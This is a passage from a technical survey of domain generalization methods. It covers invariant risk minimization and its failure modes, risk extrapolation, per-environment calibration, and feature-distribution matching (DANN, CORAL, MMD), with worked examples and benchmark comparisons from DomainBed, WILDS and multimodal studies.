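IRMv1 should reverse this preference. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, let the loss be half the squared error, and consider a predictor that outputs $+s$ for one colour and $-s$ for the other. The derivative in the penalty is the mean of $f(x)^2 - f(x)\,y$, which equals $s^2 - 0.8s$ in the first environment and $s^2 - 0.6s$ in the second. The first is zero at $s = 0.8$ and the second at $s = 0.6$, so no nonzero $s$ makes both zero. For a shape predictor, the derivative is $s^2 - 0.5s$ in both environments, so the penalty is zero at $s = 0.5$. At $s = 0.7$, the colour predictor has a total loss of 0.51 and a squared-derivative penalty of 0.0098, while the shape predictor at $s = 0.5$ has a loss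 of 0.75 and no penalty. The shape predictor therefore has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

Arjovsky and colleagues measured the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs of a small network:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

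IRMv1's test accuracy was about six percentage points below that of a network that never saw the colours. ERM's training accuracy is higher than the 85% achievable from colour and shape together, so the network presumably also memorised some of the wrong labels.

The comparison favours IRM, however, because, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. A user facing an unknown shift cannot choose settings this way. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and a squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM across these settings, but the network that minimised the IRMv1 objective on the training environments did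 notably worse at test than a predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty can lead to the right features here, but users cannot reliably tell from the training data which run has found them.

### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one unstable feature and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the number of environments relative to the number of unstable features matters. In the paper's model, each input mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ unstable features, whose means depend on both the label and the environment. All features are Gaussian, and the training data are unlimited. If the mixing is linear, the solution of the IRM objective uses only stable features when there are more than $d_e$ environments, and otherwise it uses unstable ones.

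Several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two independent features each have variance 1. For the label $+1$, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for the label $-1$. Each feature alone requires a different head in the two environments, but their sum has a mean of $\pm 3$ and a variance of 2 in both, so its best head is the same. The sum predicts the label correctly 98% of the time in training, and IRM's objective favors using it. In a new environment where the means are $-1$ and $-2$, the same predictor is wrong 98% of the time. A third training environment with means of 2 and 2 would have ruled out the sum, because its mean there is $\pm 4$, and no other combination of the two features has the same best head in all three environments.

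Each further environment rules out one more such combination. With 10 stable and 90 unstable features, IRM needs 91 environments. An earlier theorem for regression, by Arjovsky and colleagues, requires about 100. Few medical datasets come from that many hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues call their requirement pessimistic, and their regression experiments partly support this. With ten unstable variables and only three environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction, and its error was in most cases orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. However, IRM did not recover the weights exactly, which is what the theorems are about.

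Kamath and colleagues prove a more favorable result. Suppose the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) with some underlying parameters. Then almost any two environments suffice to determine which predictors are invariant in all of them. This is because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a grouping is unlikely to match across two environments by accident. Continuous features allow infinitely many combinations, and the version of the theorem for that case requires a continuum of training environments.

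Deep networks can also fail in a way that adding training environments does not easily prevent. Suppose there are 100 unstable features, each with variance 1. Nearly all inputs from one environment then lie at a distance of about 10 from that environment's mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the stable features for inputs within a certain distance of the training means, and all features for inputs farther away. If that distance is 14, at most four in a million training inputs fall outside it, so the penalty is almost zero. On those few inputs the predictor behaves like ERM, which slightly lowers the training loss. In a new environment whose means are far enough away, almost every input falls outside, so the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly all of them. If the unstable features point the opposite way in that environment, the predictor's error rate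 can exceed 97%.

This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn a sharp boundary around the training data, even though that boundary hardly affects its loss. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap. They cite Ahuja and colleagues' argument that IRM can beat ERM only if the environments overlap substantially. The environments in Colored MNIST overlap substantially, because both contain all digits in both colours.

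In real data, the environments may have no feature vectors in common. If each of two hospitals has its own machine, the features can record which machine took the image, and then no feature vector occurs in both hospitals. A single head can apply one rule to images from the first machine and another to images from the second and still be optimal in both hospitals, so the IRM constraint excludes nothing. IRM helps in the portable-machine example only because both hospitals use both kinds of machine.

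### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even with one unstable feature and unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, and changed how often each agrees with the label. In their version, shape agrees 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and, as in the original, 10% of the time at test. Shape is the stronger signal throughout, so this problem should be easier than the original.

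The predictors of interest take their sign from the shape. Let $a$ be the size of the output when shape and colour agree and $b$ the size when they conflict. If colour is misleading in a share $\beta$ of images, the IRMv1 penalty for that environment is zero when

$$a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1) = a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta)$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a, b)$ that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Adding a third environment therefore rules out no more solutions. One solution, $a = b = 0.8$, ignores colour. Another, $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.29$, depends heavily on colour but has a lower training loss, so IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects it.

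| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and increasing $\lambda$ makes this worse. This happens because IRMv1 uses a single multiplier. With squared loss, the derivative with respect to that multiplier averages $f(x)\,(f(x) - y)$ over all inputs, so outputs that are too large in one group can cancel outputs that are too small in another. Here the predictor is slightly overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they conflict. The exact IRM constraint prevents this cancellation because it applies to each output value separately.

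More training environments of the same kind would not help unless colour were misleading in 29–71% of images on average. The failure was milder in trained networks. On Colored MNIST images with these percentages, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRMv1 became visibly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately.

With limited data, shape will not agree with the label in exactly 75% of cases in every environment. Kamath and colleagues simulated this with three environments in which shape was right 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time, and found that only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the constraint exactly. In practice, $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to allow for sampling noise, and there is no established way to choose it. Ahuja and colleagues analysed a version that only requires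 the derivatives to be close to zero, and bounded the number of samples it needs.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives how much data ERM needs from each environment. This requirement falls as the number of environments grows, down to a fixed minimum. The proof is unconvincing because one step assumes that a single classifier trained on all environments fits them at least as well, on average, as separate classifiers trained on each. That assumption fails if two environments have opposite labels for the same inputs, because the separate classifiers make no errors while the single one is wrong half the time.

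### Equal losses instead of equal heads

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, replaced the condition on the head with a condition on the losses. If a predictor's loss differs between training environments, a new environment may continue the trend and make it worse. With $m$ environments, their first version of the method minimises

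$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^m R_e$$

When $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the objective is the loss in the worst training environment. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ extrapolates beyond that environment. In Colored MNIST, taking error rate as the loss, a classifier that uses colour has losses of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments, and one that uses shape has a loss of 0.25 in both. Colour still has the lower worst-case loss, at 0.2 against 0.25. When $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the objective is twice the larger loss minus the smaller, which is 0.3 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape is now better. The 0.3 is the loss the colour classifier would have in a hypothetical third environment that continues the trend.

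Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler and more stable. It adds the variance of the losses to their average:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{e=1}^m R_e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

This penalty needs no derivative with respect to a dummy head. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), which applies such methods to engineering data, reports that the penalty's developers argue it also handles covariate shift, where IRM can easily fail.

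Equal losses are the wrong target when some environments are noisier than others. In the three-variable example, the causal predictor $\hat y = x_1$ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The predictor $\hat y = x_2$ has an error of 1 in both, so risk extrapolation would select $x_2$, the unstable variable. IRM was designed to allow for such differences in noise.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to penalties on the variance of the losses. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) add that the variance penalty lacked a theoretical justification. They propose penalizing the square root of the variance instead, and give a rule for setting the penalty's strength. The square root also penalizes small differences between losses more strongly. When the gap between two losses shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the variance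 falls by a factor of 100, but its square root falls only by a factor of 10.

Other researchers have kept the IRM penalty and changed how networks are trained with it. One proposal adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much the features retain about the input. Another is a Bayesian version, and a third, Pareto IRM, addresses the conflict between lowering the training loss and lowering the penalty. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the approach to unlabeled data.

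### Calibration in every environment

The test images in Colored MNIST look just like training images, so scores that detect unfamiliar inputs would miss the shift. Softmax confidence does not help either. A classifier that has learned the pooled training data perfectly is 94% confident when shape and colour agree and 65% confident when they conflict. In the test environment they agree on 30% of images, and the classifier is right on only 25% of those. Withholding the less confident 70% of answers would lower the error rate from 90% to 75%, which is still much worse than guessing.

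A classifier can be well calibrated on pooled training data and still be badly calibrated at test. One that uses only colour and always reports a confidence of 0.85 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on the two training environments together. Within each environment, the ECE is 0.05, because the classifier is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. In the test environment, the ECE is 0.75.

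Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turn this observation into a criterion for good features. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted probability that the label is 1. They require calibration in every environment separately:

$$P\big(y = 1 \mid g(x) = c, \; e\big) = c \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ and environment } e$$

A confidence based on colour would have to be 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, but a function of the image alone cannot give two values for the same image. A confidence based on shape is 0.75 in both environments, so it satisfies the criterion.

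Calibration in every environment is a form of IRM's invariance with the prediction as the feature. If $g$ is calibrated in every environment, inputs with the same $g(x)$ have the same expected label everywhere. Conversely, if a representation is invariant, the best head on it is calibrated in every environment where it is used. Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated in every environment uses no spurious correlations. They propose methods that improve calibration across environments, either during training or by modifying an existing model, and report better performance on unseen environments.

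The criterion is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty because it applies at each level of confidence. It rules out the predictor that IRMv1 wrongly accepted in the two-bit problem. When shape and colour conflict, that predictor's output of 0.29 corresponds to a 65% probability that the shape is right, but the shape is right 69% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

Requiring calibration in every training environment does not remove the need for many environments. In the example with two unstable Gaussian features, a classifier that uses their sum is perfectly calibrated in both training environments but fails in the new one. Some condition on the number or variety of training environments is therefore necessary. Estimating calibration separately for each environment and confidence level also takes more labelled data than estimating it once.

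Calibration appeals to people who deploy models because they can measure it. A hospital network can compute the ECE at each site without retraining the model, and a model that is overconfident at one site and underconfident at another probably relies on something that differs between them. Temperature scaling on the pooled data would hide the difference between sites without removing it. Selective prediction would still need another score, because the shape classifier outputs 0.75 for every image.

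### When invariance helps

Discarding an unstable feature has a cost, and whether it pays depends on the test environment. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works this out for the two-bit problem. A feature that agrees with the label a share $p$ of the time has a correlation of $2p - 1$ with it. Let $\gamma$ be this correlation for the stable feature, $\bar\rho$ the average for the unstable feature in training, and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ its value at test. Li proves that ERM (logistic regression with a penalty on large weights) follows the unstable feature whenever $\bar\rho > \gamma$. Its error rate at test then exceeds that of the stable rule by

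$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

In Colored MNIST, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\bar\rho = 0.7$ and $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.8$, so following colour adds 65 percentage points of error, from 25% to 90%. If colour were right 85% of the time at test, following it would reduce error by 10 percentage points. The two rules have the same error rate when colour is right as often as shape. The trained model does not determine whether colour will be more or less reliable than shape in a new environment. For a simulation in which Li kept the training data fixed and changed only the test environment, the formula gives the same shortcut an error rate of 15% in one test environment and 65% in the other, compared with 22.5% for the stable rule in both.

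Li also shows that when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly, ERM still gives the unstable feature some weight, but always less than the stable one, so it makes no errors in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated something similar. When people label images by looking at them, the image nearly determines the label, and this relation is much the same everywhere. ERM should do well on such data, which may help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found it as good as the specialised methods on image benchmarks. Invariance is more useful when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. The image then leaves some doubt about the label, and the network can rely on an unstable feature to reduce it. Li's model has only two binary features with independent errors, so it explains the mechanism but does not predict how often it occurs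 in practice.

Invariance can also be too strict. If hospitals differ in how faint a shadow they record as pneumonia, the relation between the shadow and the label changes from hospital to hospital, and no single head is best in all of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chaos Is a LADDER* that, in a simple version of this situation, any one classifier of a common additive form trained on all environments has some avoidable error, which grows with the variation between environments.

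Their method, LADDER, learns two representations of each image, one for predicting the label and one for the style of the environment, such as background or lighting. It trains a separate head for each training environment. For a new environment, it collects unlabelled images and measures the distance $d_e$ between their distribution of styles and that of each training environment. It then averages the outputs of the heads for the nearest environments, with weights proportional to $e^{-d_e/\tau}$. If $\tau = 1$ and the two nearest environments are at distances 1 and 2, their heads get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Style affects how much weight each head gets but is not an input to any head, which makes it harder for a head to use style as a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on satellite images and on wildlife photographs from camera traps.

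LADDER needs many environments too. Part of its error bound shrinks as the training environments fill the space of possible styles. Halving that part takes twice as many environments if styles vary along one dimension, and sixteen times as many if they vary along four. The method also assumes that environments with similar styles have similar labelling rules. Two hospitals with the same machines but different diagnostic habits would violate this assumption, and unlabelled images would not reveal the violation.

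## Matching feature distributions across domains

IRM lets the features have a different distribution in each environment, as long as the same head is best in all of them. An older family of methods aims to make the feature distribution the same across environments, which this literature calls domains. If images from two hospitals produce features with the same distribution, nobody can tell from the features which hospital an image came from, so a head cannot rely on the look of one hospital's machine.

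Researchers match feature distributions in two settings, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes by the data available during training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, training includes unlabelled inputs from the test domain, and a penalty matches their features to those of the labelled data. In domain generalization, training includes no data from the test domain, so the penalty matches features across the training domains, in the hope that features from a new domain will match them too.

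### Three penalties

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues described in 2016, add a second classifier $q$ that tries to guess the domain $d_i$ of each input from its features. The encoder learns to predict the label while making this guess as hard as possible:

$$\min_{f, W, b} \; \max_{q} \;\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \ell\big(W f(x_i) + b, \; y_i\big) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_i \ell\big(q(f(x_i)), \; d_i\big)$$

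In the adaptation setting, the first sum covers only the labelled inputs. A gradient reversal layer between $f$ and $q$ allows everything to be trained at once. It passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by $-\lambda$, so each training step improves the domain classifier and changes the encoder in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. With two equally common domains, a domain classifier that always gives each domain a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The best possible classifier has a loss of $\ln 2$ minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions, and this divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. In practice $q$ is never the best possible classifier, and the encoder may only learn to raise the current classifier's loss without matching the distributions.

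CORAL (correlation alignment), by Sun and Saenko, avoids the contest between two networks. It compares the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the $d$ features in the two domains:

$$\frac{1}{4d^2} \, \|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2$$

where the norm is the square root of the summed squared entries. If two features of variance 1 have a correlation of 0.8 in one domain and 0 in the other, two entries differ by 0.8 and the penalty is $1.28/16 = 0.08$. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested also matches the means. CORAL does not respond to other differences. A feature that is always $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, so the penalty is zero.

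The third penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k$, a measure of similarity such as $k(z, z') = \exp(-\|z - z'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and compares the average similarity within each domain with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E\, k(z_1, z_1') + \mathbb E\, k(z_2, z_2') - 2\, \mathbb E\, k(z_1, z_2)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_1'$ are independent draws from the first domain, and $z_2$ and $z_2'$ from the second. With this kernel, the value is zero only for identical distributions. It is about 0.04 for the feature that is always $\pm 1$ and the Gaussian when $\sigma = 1$, so MMD detects the difference that CORAL misses. The weakness of MMD is that it depends on the choice of $\sigma$. If all features of each domain lie at a single point and the two points are 1 apart, the value is 0.79, again with $\sigma = 1$. At a distance of 5, it is close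 to its maximum of 2 and hardly changes as the points move, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Implementations therefore often add up kernels of several widths.

### When the classes are not equally common

The usual argument for matching feature distributions relies on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. A classifier's error in the test domain is at most the sum of its error in the training domain, a measure of the difference between the two distributions, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Matching the features reduces the difference between the distributions, but Zhao and colleagues showed in 2019 that it can also increase the best classifier's combined error, and that it must do so when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains.

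Suppose 20% of the images in hospital A and 80% in hospital B show pneumonia, and the features have the same distribution in both. Any head then predicts pneumonia for the same share $q$ of images in each hospital. The share of predicted cases minus the share of true cases equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives. The error rate is the sum of those two rates, so it is at least as large as their difference:

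$$\mathrm{err}_A \ge |q - 0.2|, \qquad \mathrm{err}_B \ge |0.8 - q|, \qquad \mathrm{err}_A + \mathrm{err}_B \ge 0.6$$

A head with $q = 0.5$ is wrong on at least 30% of images in each hospital. A head with $q = 0.2$ can be perfect in A but is wrong on at least 60% of images in B. Without the constraint, a head using a feature that detects the shadow on the lung could classify every image correctly in both hospitals.

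The penalty in DANN pushes the encoder to remove the shadow, a reliable feature, along with the look of the machine, because a domain classifier that sees only the shadow identifies the hospital correctly 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.50 instead of 0.69. If the feature distributions match only approximately, the limit is weaker. Let $t$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The shares of positive predictions can then differ by at most $t$, so the errors must sum to at least $0.6 - t$. Zhao and colleagues state a similar trade-off in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

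Uncertainty estimates that depend only on the features cannot reveal the problem, because if the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the estimates. A head may be always correct in domain A and wrong on 60% of images in domain B, yet its confidence has the same distribution in both. If its confidence is always 1, its expected calibration error is 0 in A and 0.6 in B.

In PACS, the most common benchmark in this field, the proportions of the classes differ between domains. It contains 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Houses and people make up 43% of the photographs but 6% of the sketches. If the features of photographs and sketches had the same distribution, the error rates of any classifier using those features would sum to at least 0.37 across the two domains.

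Matching can fail even when class frequencies are equal if the test domain has no labels. An encoder could give healthy patients in B the features of sick patients in A, and sick patients in B the features of healthy patients in A. The distributions would match and the penalty would be zero, but every prediction in B would be wrong.

### Matching within classes, or matching only the support

Conditional alignment compares images only with images of the same class. It requires $p(z \mid y, d)$ to be the same in every domain $d$, and C-DANN, a variant of DANN, enforces this with a domain classifier. The shadow on the lung satisfies this condition however common pneumonia is, so the bound of 0.6 no longer applies. Any remaining difference between the domains is label shift, which reweighting the class probabilities can correct. However, conditional alignment needs labels in every domain. In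 the adaptation setting, the model's own predictions have to replace the missing labels, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

Conditional alignment can still discard useful features if they work in only some domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, each $+1$ or $-1$. In the first two domains, the first feature equals the label and the second is noise. In the other two, the second equals the label and the first is noise. Neither feature has the same distribution given the label in all four domains, so conditional alignment excludes each of them on its own. Their sum satisfies the condition, since for a positive label it is 2 or 0 with equal probability in every domain. A head that uses the sum is right 75% of the time, while one that used whichever feature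 equals the label in each domain would always be right.

Their method, MESSI, therefore matches domains selectively. It has six small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to an image's features. An expert's features for a class are matched across two domains only to the extent that the router sends that class to that expert in both. In the four-domain example, this would help only if something else in the image indicated which feature was reliable. On PACS, the same architecture reached 89.1% accuracy without any matching, 87.1% when every class was matched across all pairs of domains, and 90.9% with the full method.

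Nguyen and colleagues also varied the weight of the class-conditional penalty on one split of PACS, with three training domains and one held out. They used a probe to measure how well the domain could still be predicted from the features.

| Weight of the penalty | Probe's accuracy at naming the domain | Accuracy on the held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
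| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At the largest weight, the probe identified the domain about as often as chance (33% for three domains), so the features were almost fully invariant. They were also almost useless for classification, with accuracy close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. At the weight that generalized best, the probe still identified the domain of nine images in ten, so that network was far from the invariance the theory requires. The gain of 2.4 percentage points comes from a single split.

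CORAL was similarly sensitive on rotated and coloured digits. Nguyen and colleagues raised the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of images fixed. At the lowest penalty weight, accuracy fell from a peak of 72.0% to 69.4% with 17 domains. At a weight 500 times as large, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. Matching may not explain all of the decline, because each domain contributed fewer images as the number of domains grew and the comparison has no ERM baseline. But the decline was larger at the higher weight, which suggests that matching explains much of it.

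*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) sets two requirements that are much weaker than equal distributions. A single head must be able to minimise the error in both domains, and the features must have the same support, meaning that the same feature values occur in both domains, though not necessarily equally often. The lung shadow meets both requirements, because both hospitals have images with it and images without it. Support matters because a head trained in hospital A has had no training on feature values that occur only in B.

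The guarantee covers only covariate shift, so it does not apply if a portable machine predicts disease in one hospital but not in another. A finite sample also makes it hard to tell whether two supports are equal, so in practice Ruan and colleagues penalise information about the domain and use contrastive training to keep the features informative about the label. They reported their best results when they started from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions.

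### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because published comparisons used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The choice of settings matters most, because tuning on the test domain favours a method, as it did for IRM on Colored MNIST. DomainBed supports three ways of choosing:

- Training-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain resembles them.
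- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a network without each training domain in turn and tests it on the missing one, treating the domains as a sample from a larger population.
- Oracle selection uses images from the test domain, with at most 20 looks and no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, holding out each domain in turn. It tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

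Ordinary training (ERM) beat the best published results on all four datasets compared. On PACS it averaged 85.7% against 84.5%, and on Office-Home, a set of household objects in four styles, 67.5% against 65.5%. This comparison favours ERM, because most earlier work on PACS used an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), while DomainBed used a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) and strong data augmentation. Comparing algorithms within DomainBed is fairer. In the version published in 2021, CORAL, which matches covariances, had the best average over the seven datasets under training-domain validation, at 67.5%, less than one point above ERM's 66.6%.

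In most DomainBed datasets, the domains differ in style. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects ten datasets whose domains arise in practice, such as hospitals, camera traps and regions of the world. They tested CORAL, IRM and a method that gives more weight to domains with high loss, and none consistently improved on ERM. In detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, ERM was about 70% accurate and CORAL about 60%, although both figures varied by several points between training runs.

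CORAL and DANN were designed for adaptation, so testing them without data from the new hospital may understate what they can do. In 2022, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, in many cases from the test domains. The gains were still limited, and neither DANN nor CORAL consistently beat ERM with good augmentation. On the tissue slides, pretraining on the extra images without labels worked better than matching feature distributions.

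### Checking the recent numbers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LFME*, reran ERM and 23 published methods on five DomainBed datasets, using ResNet-18. CORAL averaged 59.4%, ERM 58.1%, DANN 56.9% and MMD 53.2%. MMD's average is low because of DomainNet, which has 345 classes and where its accuracy was 7.9% with a standard error of 6.2. On the other four datasets, MMD averaged 64.5% and ERM 63.8%, so the MMD penalty seems to have destabilised training on DomainNet without doing harm elsewhere. The two versions of the method by Ruan and colleagues averaged 57.8% and 57.9%, slightly below ERM, but these runs did not start from CLIP.

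With ResNet-50, CORAL averaged 63.9% and ERM 62.8%. The larger network raised ERM's accuracy by 4.7 points, while CORAL beat ERM by about one point at either network size. Averaging the weights of many checkpoints from one training run, a technique called SWAD, brought ERM to 66.9% and CORAL to 67.3%. Chen and colleagues took the two SWAD figures from earlier work.

Architecture has a larger effect than the method, so a table that mixes networks can mislead. For example, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) label all of the following PACS results ResNet-50, but describe their baselines as "reported or reproduced" without saying which are which. The next table sets these results beside the reruns by Chen and colleagues. The method Fishr matches the variance of the loss gradients across domains.

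| Method | Nguyen and colleagues, labelled ResNet-50 | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| MMD | 81.4% | 81.3% | not run |
| IRM | 81.1% | 80.9% | not run |
| DANN | 79.4% | 79.2% | not run |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 81.3% | not run |

On PACS, the 2026 figures for MMD, IRM and DANN are within 0.2 points of the ResNet-18 reruns. On the three other datasets that both papers cover, they differ by at most 0.3 points, except for MMD on DomainNet. The figures for ERM and Fishr are much higher than the ResNet-18 reruns. The most likely explanation is that the MMD, IRM and DANN rows come from ResNet-18, though neither paper confirms this. If so, they should be compared with ERM's ResNet-18 figure of 79.8%, and MMD and IRM did slightly better than ERM on PACS rather than worse.

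CORAL's position is also uncertain because its results against ERM are inconsistent. It trails ERM by 0.3 points in the 2026 table, but leads by 1.9 in the ResNet-50 reruns and by 0.7 in DomainBed's published results. The evidence favours a small gain over ERM. MESSI's own 90.9% cannot be compared with any row of the table because it uses a newer transformer, with which ERM alone reaches 86.2%.

### Video, sound and other signals

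Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied DomainBed's approach to models that combine several kinds of input. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, using ERM and eight specialised methods, and chose settings by training-domain validation. One of the eight, JAT, uses gradient reversal on the features of each kind of input and on the combined features, but none is DANN, CORAL or MMD in its original form.

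| Task | ERM | JAT | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Motor faults at new speeds (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment in another language (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is mostly right for JAT. Its advantage on the human, animal and cartoon videos is smaller than the variation between random seeds. Its 3.2-point advantage on the kitchen videos disappeared when transformers replaced the convolutional networks, with both methods at about 56%. MOOSA's 8-point gain on motor faults is not marginal, but MOOSA relies on self-supervised tasks, such as predicting one signal from another, rather than on matching domains.

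The benchmark also used the human, animal and cartoon videos to test whether the models were less confident when their predictions were wrong. It measured this with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The area was 0.140 for ERM, 0.133 for JAT and 0.121 for the best method. CMRF, another specialised method, was slightly more accurate than ERM but had the worst area, 0.171, so its higher accuracy did not bring better selective prediction.

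For OOD detection, the models had to distinguish these videos from the kitchen videos, which came from a different dataset. When cartoons were the held-out domain, all nine methods did worse than guessing, rating cartoon versions of known actions as less familiar than the kitchen videos. JAT's AUROC was 41% and ERM's was 46%, so gradient reversal had not made the new style look familiar.

### Test domains in the pretraining data

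Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP on the same videos without further training. The largest CLIP model reached 91.1% on the human, animal and cartoon videos, 20 points above the best trained method and close to the 92.8% of a model trained on the test domain. On the kitchen videos it reached only 33.0%, far below ERM. A plausible reason is that the web contains many captioned pictures of cartoons and animals but few first-person videos of people washing dishes. If so, cartoons are a new domain for the networks trained on humans and animals, but not for CLIP.

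Smaller networks have a milder version of the problem. Nearly all PACS results come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs. In the 2026 table, ERM's accuracy was 95.9% with photographs held out and 77.1% with sketches held out. Even with the PACS photographs held out, the network had already been trained on more than a million others.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that existing benchmarks overestimate how well CLIP handles unseen domains. They cite work from 2024 in which retraining CLIP on cleaner data lowered its performance under shift. They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 other datasets. They scored how unfamiliar each dataset was relative to ImageNet, using SNGP for the images and a separate score for the class names. The more unfamiliar the dataset, the less fine-tuning helped,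 with a correlation of $-0.76$. The correlation was $-0.10$ for the image score alone and $-0.61$ for the class-name score. Unfamiliar classes thus mattered more than unfamiliar-looking images, and matching features across domains does not address new classes.

Retraining CLIP without a given domain is difficult, so Son and colleagues tried to make it forget one. As in DANN, a classifier learned to tell DomainNet images from random noise while the encoder learned to prevent this. Training on ordinary captioned images continued at the same time. Mean accuracy over the six DomainNet domains was 42.2%, compared with 51.3% after the same training without forgetting. Accuracy was also lower on ImageNet (48.8% versus 52.0%) and on average over the 33 datasets (45.5% versus 49.7%). The result shows that adversarial matching can remove class information along with domain information. Because accuracy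 fell so broadly, it is not a good estimate of how CLIP would perform if it had never seen such images.

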